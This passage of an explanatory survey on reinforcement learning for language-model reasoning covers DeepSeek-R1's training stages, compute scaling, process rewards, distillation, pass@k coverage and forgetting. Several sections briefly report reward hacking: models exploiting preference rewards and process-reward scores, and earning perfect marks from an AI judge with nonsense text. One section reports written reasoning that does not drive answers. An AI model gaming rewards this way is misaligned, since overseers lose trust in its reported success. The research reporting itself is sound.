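4. Train again with both automatic checks and reward models, for 1,700 steps.

The table gives scores after each stage to show what that stage contributed. The Codeforces rating measures competitive programming, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge general responses.

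| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training with rewards from automatic checks in stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but barely changed how well the model followed instructions. Most of the improvement in general responses came in stage 4. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of that stage, because the model began to exploit them when training with them ran longer.

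Stage 3 is unusual by the standards of classical reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original base model instead of continuing from the stage 2 model, which influenced the new model only through the text it had generated. The new model still scored slightly higher on AIME than the stage 2 model. Reward training can thus be used to produce examples for supervised learning.

Other developers have used similar sequences. According to Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models, the largest model first learned from long worked solutions, then trained on just 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 training steps in this second stage. A third stage taught it to answer with or without written reasoning, and a fourth used rewards for a wide range of general tasks.

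DeepSeek had changed its method by V3.2, released in December 2025. It used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. These models then generated training data for a single general model, which went through a final round of reinforcement learning on reasoning, tool use and human preferences together.

Few developers disclose how they divide computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised processor running for an hour). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. DeepSeek put the figure for V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Khatri and colleagues also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute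 between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Neither company published its pretraining total alongside these increases, so they don't show what share of compute went to reinforcement learning.

### Agents that work on software

An agent that repairs software can also train on verifiable rewards. The developer gives it an isolated computer with a copy of a program that has a known bug. The agent edits files and runs commands, and then the original project's tests determine the reward. The training update covers only the tokens that the agent wrote.

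DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks for R1 because running the tests slowed training too much. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The gap was larger on AIME 2024, a math competition, where R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

Other groups soon showed that automatic checks could work for longer tasks. In July 2025 the Agentica project and Together AI released DeepSWE, which they had trained from Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks with no new example solutions. A repair earned a reward of 1 if it passed the selected tests within a time limit and 0 otherwise. After six days of training on 64 processors, the model solved about 42% of SWE-bench Verified problems, up from about 23%. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 agent tasks, including some that a language model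 had written along with the programs that check them. Generating tasks increases the supply, but the rewards are only as reliable as the checking programs.

A program can pass every test and still contain a fault that no test covers. Passing tests is therefore weaker evidence of success than checkmate in chess, which is a win by definition.

### How results grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out whether early results predict later ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and set 1,000 aside. Every 100 steps they measured the average success rate on the unseen problems, with 16 attempts at each. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

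R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For example, if R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 2, the success rate is 0.40 at C_mid. Doubling the compute raises it to 0.52, a second doubling to 0.58 and a third to 0.59.

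The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half. The prediction was for new problems from the same collection, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of task.

Some choices changed the ceiling. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratios in the update. Reducing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but led to higher final scores, so someone relying on a short trial could have picked the worse method. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the compute. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished recipe, however, the ceiling hardly moved and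 the main effect was on how fast the model improved, apparently because the remaining components made up for the missing one.

An alternative to the S-shaped curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, where each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. In April 2026, Meta reported this pattern in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fits both curves to the first 200 training steps of Qwen3-14B-Base and tests them up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics.

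A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the straight line has to bend eventually. The experiment suggests that we can't predict where it will bend using data from before the bend. A developer who sees steady gains per doubling can reasonably expect similar gains from another one or two doublings, but has little basis for estimating the final score.

### One bit per attempt

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy criticised outcome rewards on different grounds from the 2024 post on RLHF. A model may work on a problem for minutes and then receive a single result, which training applies to every token, including wrong turns on the way to a right answer. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", though he thought earlier methods were worse.

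Information theory puts a number on the straw. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

An attempt therefore yields at most one bit of information, whether it has 100 tokens or 30,000. Ignoring the format reward, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides information. If the model gives the tokens of a passage a geometric mean probability of 0.25, each carries two bits on average, and 5,000 tokens carry 10,000 bits.

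These figures measure how unpredictable the data are, not how useful they are. A record of coin tosses contains one bit per toss, but a model would learn nothing more from it after learning that the coin was fair. Most of the bits in a passage concern wording, names and other details unrelated to solving problems, while the result of an attempt is always about success. A pretrained model may also need few bits, since picking one of 1,000 methods it already knows takes only about ten. AlphaZero became superhuman even though each of its games ended in just a win, draw or loss, but its search also gave the network a target for every move.

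The criticism is stronger as a point about efficiency. Generating 30,000 tokens to obtain one bit of feedback uses a lot of compute, and researchers have looked for ways to get more feedback from each attempt.

#### Scoring the steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. When they used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem, 78.2% of the chosen solutions were correct, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers.

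Choosing among finished solutions is easier than providing a reward that a model can't exploit. A process reward scores the steps of a solution, which gives the model more information than a reward for the final answer alone, but some of that information is wrong. DeepSeek reports in its supplement that its process reward models were good at ranking responses but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. Researchers had trouble defining a step, automatic labels were unreliable, human labels were too expensive, and the language model learned to exploit the scores. Karpathy raised the same problem in the interview, describing a model that earned perfect marks from an AI judge with solutions that trailed off into nonsense like "dhdhdhdh".

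#### Predicting the result

PPO's value function can assign credit to individual steps without a label for each one, because it learns from final results. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics. PPO did considerably worse at the usual setting of λ = 0.95, but came close to GRPO at λ = 1, where the advantage is just the final reward minus the value function's prediction. At λ = 0.95, the advantage also depends on how the prediction changes from step to step. Those changes were supposed to locate the mistake, but they made the results worse.

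The researchers' explanation is that a model which checks its work may contradict what it wrote earlier, so a mistake halfway through is a poor guide to the final answer. But the problem may lie more in how the value function was trained than in the idea of using one. In April 2025 researchers at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with VAPO, a version of PPO that trains the value function before it starts training the model and adjusts λ to the length of the response. It scored 60% on AIME 2024, while DAPO, which has no value function, had scored 50% with the same base model. VAPO changed several other things, but the result shows that learned values can work on long reasoning.

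#### Learning from a teacher

A stronger model can supply feedback on every token. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 47.0% when it was instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning is ordinary imitation, and the student learns only from states that the teacher reached.

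*On-policy distillation* removes that weakness. The student writes the response, and the teacher scores each token by

ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −3.9 and applies only to that token. This is close to DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that a learner reaches. In the Qwen3 report, an 8-billion-parameter student trained this way reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

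A tenfold saving supports Karpathy's complaint about inefficiency. But a teacher's feedback doesn't replace outcome rewards, because someone has to train the teacher first, and both R1 and the large Qwen3 models had learned from outcome rewards. Such feedback is most useful for passing on an ability that another model already has.

### Right answers with idle reasoning

Rewarding a model only for its answer does not ensure that its written reasoning affects that answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained small instruction-tuned models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

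To measure *causal importance*, they cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to its final answer. The score is the average divergence between these probabilities and the one after the full reasoning. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything, and that probability never changes, the score is zero because the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stays at 0.1 until a calculation near the end and then jumps to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 at every cut before the jump.

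To test *sufficiency*, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. Reasoning counts as sufficient if both versions lead to the same answer. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

With Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1 out of a possible 0.69. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. The likely reason is that many of the puzzles didn't require written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer directly, it did as well or better on the tasks with low scores.

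The result refutes the assumption that rewarding right answers automatically produces reasoning people can check. Large models often can't solve hard mathematics problems without reasoning, so the result doesn't show that their reasoning on those problems is useless. Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. A small amount of fine-tuning on good reasoning before reward training raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, with no loss of accuracy.

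DeepSeek's reward for using one language is a simpler example of the same kind of fix. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the reasoning in one language and barely changed mathematics scores, but slightly lowered coding scores. Making reasoning readable can reduce performance somewhat when unreadable reasoning works.

### Tasks without a checker

Most writing has no single correct answer to check against, though rubrics and AI judges can score it. DeepSeek found that a language model can reliably compare a short answer with a known one, but this comparison works less well for essays, because two good essays may have little in common. For R1, DeepSeek relied on human-supervised examples for such tasks and kept reward training short.

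Another approach needs only an example of a good answer. The model writes some reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the example, so no program has to decide whether a different answer is equally good. For short answers, this reward has the same average as a pass-or-fail reward for matching the example exactly, but it is less noisy because it uses the probability of a match instead of checking one sampled answer.

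If the reward is the probability of the example answer, it becomes too small to be useful when the answer is long. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.55 makes the answer almost 200 million times as likely, but the reward is still about 10⁻⁵², which is effectively zero. Using the logarithm of the probability avoids this problem because it rises from about −139 to −120, a difference that training can use.

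*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on Qwen and Llama models. On mathematics with short answers, log-probability rewards matched or beat pass-or-fail rewards. On long answers and proofs, the models learned nothing from raw probabilities, as expected from the arithmetic. Log-probabilities worked, but only about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the same answers without any reasoning.

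The models had almost stopped reasoning. Their written reasoning shrank early in training with every log-probability reward. It recovered when the answers were short mathematics answers but stayed very short when the answers were long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept it longer by rewarding length or adding a KL penalty, but results got worse. Part of the update for this reward is ordinary fine-tuning on the example, and once the reasoning is gone, the update contains little else. In these experiments, reward training on tasks without a checker therefore ended up close to imitation.

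## Whether reward training adds abilities or strengthens existing ones

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became about five times as accurate on AIME 2024 during reward training. It may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. Average accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers give the model from before reward training many attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds.

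### Many attempts at the same problem

The share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts is its *pass@k*. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include at least one success 92% of the time. Researchers often use pass@k at large k to estimate a model's *coverage*, the probability it already gives to good responses.

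Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has only two problems:

| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on a large scale. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had undergone reward training on mathematics. The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Tests of programming and of mathematics with diagrams gave the same result. In one training run that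 they tracked throughout, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and at least one response to 24 of them used sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

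The researchers also looked for simpler causes of the narrowing. Trained models write less varied text, but raising the sampling temperature to restore the variety reversed only part of the narrowing. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Six different algorithms gave similar results. All of them left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so reward training had not even made most of the base model's rare successes reliable.

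Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reward training can achieve. They contrast this with a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and beat its own base model at every k. But R1 was itself trained with outcome rewards, so the comparison shows only that a small model can gain more from a large model's solutions than from its own attempts.

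### Combining known skills

Two other papers from 2025, however, suggest that reward training can add abilities. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual and found that it could solve some problems that the base model could not, even when the base model was sampled extensively. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model separate functions such as f and g without showing it f(g(x)). Reward training then taught it to combine them, and it could use what it had learned in new settings.

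Attempts to get the same effect elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model given supervised examples with two chained sub-problems learned to solve chains of three to five through reward training. Without any chained examples, reward training did not help, although the model could solve each sub-problem separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reward training but nearly always failed problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training directly on tasks that combine skills, because this also improves the individual skills, while training only on individual skills may not be enough for a model to combine them.

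In all these experiments on pretrained models, nobody can be sure that a combination of skills is new to the model, because large models are pretrained on a great deal of text in which people combine skills.

### Shortcuts in an artificial language

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this difficulty by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented language. The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one of up to three longer strings. In one version, a expands to qs, q to nd, and s to iq. A contraction reverses an expansion. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

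In reward training, the model had to contract a string to a single letter. It could contract ndiq in three steps:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

The reward was 1 if the response had the right format and ended in the right letter, whether or not each step was valid. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. There were five levels of difficulty, with 16 test problems at each.

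| Difficulty | Problems the pretrained model solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After reward training, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained on only the first three levels. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so a program could check each step and show how the model reached its solutions. At first the model became better at single contractions. From about step 5,000 it began to merge successive contractions, such as going straight from nds to a, and by about step 12,500 these merged steps outnumbered single contractions. Later it also carried out independent contractions together, such as going from ndiq to qs. By the end of training, most of its merged steps had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was not relying on new lucky guesses each time.

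*Rejection fine-tuning*, the version of filtered fine-tuning that uses only successful responses, improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts. Suppose two of eight responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and four of the failures. GRPO pushes the shortcut up or down according to

(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it) = 1/2 − 4/6 = −0.17,

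so it makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the successful response, shortcut included. This is compatible with the algebra that links GRPO to filtered supervised learning, which describes the average update. Abdulsalam and colleagues used groups of only four responses, where chance matters a lot and the failures can be worth keeping.

Pretraining still determined whether the shortcuts appeared. When the pretraining text rarely contained several contractions in a row, the model never reliably learned to merge them. Abdulsalam and colleagues also made a text that had as many contractions as a more successful version, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it did about as badly as one trained on few contractions, so the model needed training examples of contractions following one another, not just of single contractions.

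They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. Meaningless symbols stood for the operations, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about them. Supervised examples taught it to remove one operation at a time. As before, reward training led it to merge steps. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long for the single-step method, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. Before reward training, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

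Some of the merged steps carried over to new cases. If ⊕ means "exactly one of these is true", then Y ⊕ Y is always false, so X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) simplifies to X. The model applied this shortcut correctly in all 20 test circuits where it was relevant. It also simplified "X or (Y ⊕ Y)" to X in seven of nine circuits, although nothing in training had required that shortcut. But it didn't simplify "(X and Y) or X" to X, which needs a different idea, in any of 11 circuits.

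This experiment is good evidence that reward training can build procedures that a model almost never used before training. The token limit makes the gain look larger, since a model with more room could have tried the slow method on the same problems. Each merged step also does the same thing as a series of steps the model already knew. The experiment does not show whether reward alone can supply a rule that the model has no way to construct.

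### Reward training before supervised fine-tuning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues suggest in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) that the narrowing comes from supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained three versions of each copy, one with GRPO, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

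GRPO worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose. From 10 billion tokens onward, GRPO alone matched the pass@1 of supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, although it used no worked solutions. When GRPO came after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning has already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so reward training mostly makes some of those solutions more likely.

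Bansal and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for all of Yue and colleagues' results, because the mathematics models in that study went straight from pretraining to reward training and still ended up solving a narrower range of problems. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than that to catch up with the trained models. Part of the gain may also come from learning to answer in the expected way. The early copies couldn't reliably follow instructions, so they had to be tested with eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models needed none.

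On harder problems from the MATH dataset, GRPO alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. With the earliest copies of the model, some runs hardly improved, and the published scores come from the runs that improved. Fine-tuning on about 23 varied solutions to each question also gave better results than GRPO at larger k (pass@8 and pass@32).

### Gains and losses in the same model

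*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reward training on mathematics. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent:

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
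| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

With a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, coverage fell on all three mathematics tests and rose from 16% to 30% on BoxNet. In total, coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons but rose sharply for both models on BoxNet, a task the untrained models seldom solved.

Qwen's AIME results changed on so few answers that the changes could easily be due to chance. Each year's test has 30 problems, and only two in each account for the change. On the 2024 test, the model had solved one problem three times in 1,024 attempts and another once, and after training it solved neither. On the 2025 test, it had never solved either of the two problems before training, and afterward it solved one 24 times and the other once.

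After reward training, a model sometimes solved a problem it had never solved in earlier attempts, or stopped solving one it had often solved. One BoxNet problem required a plan to move three boxes to their targets, one of them by way of a neighbouring square. Gemma solved it in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 afterwards. Qwen had solved one programming problem 375 times by sorting the numbers first. After training on mathematics and code together, it never solved that problem, because every program it wrote was too slow.

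Gemma's coverage of BoxNet rose even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. Pass@1 is the share of responses that are correct, while coverage (pass@1024) is the share of problems with at least one correct response. Gemma solved 14 new problems, which added 1,011 correct responses, but it lost 2,819 correct responses on the 16 problems it could already solve.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also compares the methods that Qwen used before and after reward training. The base model and the trained model each answered 240 questions 16 times, and a language model sorted the responses into *routes*, meaning different approaches to the problem. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that didn't appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of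 the base model's programs compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster search.

Sixteen responses are too few to show that a route is new. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, all 16 responses will miss it 44% of the time. The theory in the same paper also explains how coverage can rise without new methods. If training raises the chance of choosing a rare but valid method from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to almost 100%. If training favours other methods, the same process makes a previously solvable problem look unsolvable.

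### Why coverage limits learning

A model can't learn from successes it never has. If GRPO samples responses in groups of 16, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time will produce at least one success in about 15% of groups. A problem that it solves once in a million attempts will produce a success in only about one in every 62,500 groups, and the model learns nothing from the others. In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), Fan Chen and colleagues argue that the probability a pretrained model gives to good responses predicts the success of later training better than its cross-entropy loss does. The loss is an average over all text, so it can improve a lot because the model predicts common passages better, while the model remains very unlikely to solve a rare problem.

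Clay and colleagues tested the idea by rewarding models only when they produced a particular film quotation. Reward training raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B produced it from 3.5% to 99.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 0.5% to 10%. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, before or after training. When supervised fine-tuning first raised that model's rate to 43%, reward training then raised it to 100%.

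A more detailed reward can help where successes are rare. On a single AIME problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 4% of the time, training with a right-or-wrong reward raised the success rate to 10%, while a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. This example doesn't establish Clay and colleagues' conclusion that such rewards can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model, because a model that succeeds 4% of the time would almost certainly solve the problem within 128 attempts. When they suppressed the right answer beforehand, so that the success rate started at 0%, the detailed reward taught the model some of the steps but never the solution. Designing the detailed reward also required someone who already knew how to solve the problem.

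Clay and colleagues also examined a 2025 finding by Rulin Shao and colleagues that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. They got the same result with 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 prompts on many subjects, Qwen barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Another model, OLMo 3, was trained with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so Qwen's improvement must have come from tendencies it already had. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned anything from its rewards.

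### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reward training adds abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu measures two things: how often the model already produces complete solutions, and how well it carries out each necessary step when told which step to do. They give three cases:

- *Amplification*: the model sometimes produces complete solutions, and reward training makes them more frequent.
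- *Missing composition*: the model can do each step but almost never puts them together. Reward training works only if it happens to produce some complete solutions. Otherwise the model needs examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress.
- *Missing skills*: the model can't do some of the steps, and needs more pretraining or supervised examples before reward training has much to work with.

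Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns 23451 into 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. The table shows pass@1 (%) before and after the same reward training.

| Supervised training beforehand | Can do F alone | Can do G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
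|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | Yes | No | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | Yes | No | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 |
| F and G | Yes | Yes | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | Yes | Yes | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | Yes | Yes | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

Knowing both operations didn't help Qwen3-1.7B until it had seen some combinations of them. Gemma, however, went from 0 to 47.6 without seeing any. Qu found that Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to improve.

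The experiment gives stronger evidence about complete solutions than about separate steps. Models that had learned F and then 300 combinations failed at G alone, yet they improved under reward training because they could use G inside a longer solution. Qu therefore concedes that no one has yet shown that measuring the steps improves predictions. Yuan and colleagues may have succeeded where *Select and Improve* found no gain because their model produced a few correct combinations by chance. The framework suggests this explanation, but neither experiment establishes it.

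If coverage is what matters, developers can prepare for reward training by changing the pretraining data. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text increased the gain on MATH from reward training much more than using a model four times the size. A base model's pass@k was also a fair predictor of its performance after reward training.

### No successes in 1,024 attempts

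Sampling can't prove that an ability is new. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row before reward training, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. Further failures lower that limit but never bring it to zero.

The distinction is also unclear in principle, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every token, and so to every possible response. Even a model that has learned nothing "already contains" every proof anyone could write. A Go program with random settings likewise gives some probability to every legal move, and so to every brilliant game, yet few people would say that training AlphaZero only strengthened abilities it already had. A base model that finds a solution once in 200 attempts is very different from one that would need 10⁵⁰, but researchers can detect such differences only when solutions are common enough to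 appear in the number of attempts they can run.

The test settings also affect the result. Yue and colleagues, like many others, used *top-p sampling* at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. The model can never produce a solution that needs one of the excluded tokens, no matter how many times it tries. They also gave the base models no examples in the prompt, which made the comparison more uniform but may have hidden some of the models' abilities.

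Pass@k can also overstate ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen3-14B-Base reached 100% at 1,024 attempts. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 16 attempts, so this score is almost no evidence of the model's knowledge of science. Correct solutions to programming problems and BoxNet planning tasks are much harder to guess.

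The most useful evidence comes from large changes in performance on tasks with strict checks, such as Gemma's 749 successes on a BoxNet problem, and from experiments where researchers can inspect every step. This evidence shows that reward training can make a model routinely produce solutions that were practically unavailable before, but it can't establish that their probability was ever zero.

### What the model keeps

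Training on a new task can damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Reward training seems to cause less of it than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, the model trained with GRPO had kept more of its old abilities, even without a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. A robot-control model gave similar results.

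To find out why, they used a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. The new task was to label each digit with any number of the same parity, so that for a picture of a 4, every even answer was correct. Suppose the network starts with these probabilities for one picture:

| | "2" | "4" | "7" | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
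| Closest policy that is always right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Policy copied from examples that all say "4" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Both new policies are always right, but the one copied from examples is much further from the original model. Reward training tends to end near the closest policy that solves the task, while supervised fine-tuning ends near whatever policy the examples reflect. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the changes to the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

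Two experiments tested this explanation. In the first, the small network was fine-tuned on labels from the always-correct policy closest to the original network, and it forgot even less than with reward training. The second compared four methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own responses forgot less than the two that used responses from elsewhere, whether or not a method also learned from wrong answers. So training on the model's own responses protects old abilities, and supervised learning can have the same benefit if its examples are close to what the model would already write.

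The theory behind this is less settled than the measurements. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reward training converges to the closest successful policy, but their proof represents training as repeatedly filtering the model's responses and refitting the model to those that remain. Their result also conflicts with the collapse that *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* predicts for training without a penalty. The link between KL divergence and forgetting also varies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and some models with higher divergence forgot less.

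Bansal and colleagues' results support the main finding. Supervised fine-tuning lowered their model's average on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reward training left it almost unchanged. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* provides the clearest evidence that reward training can also do damage. These are some of its scores for Qwen3-14B-Base after training on mathematics:

| Test | Before | After reward training | After supervised fine-tuning |
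|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
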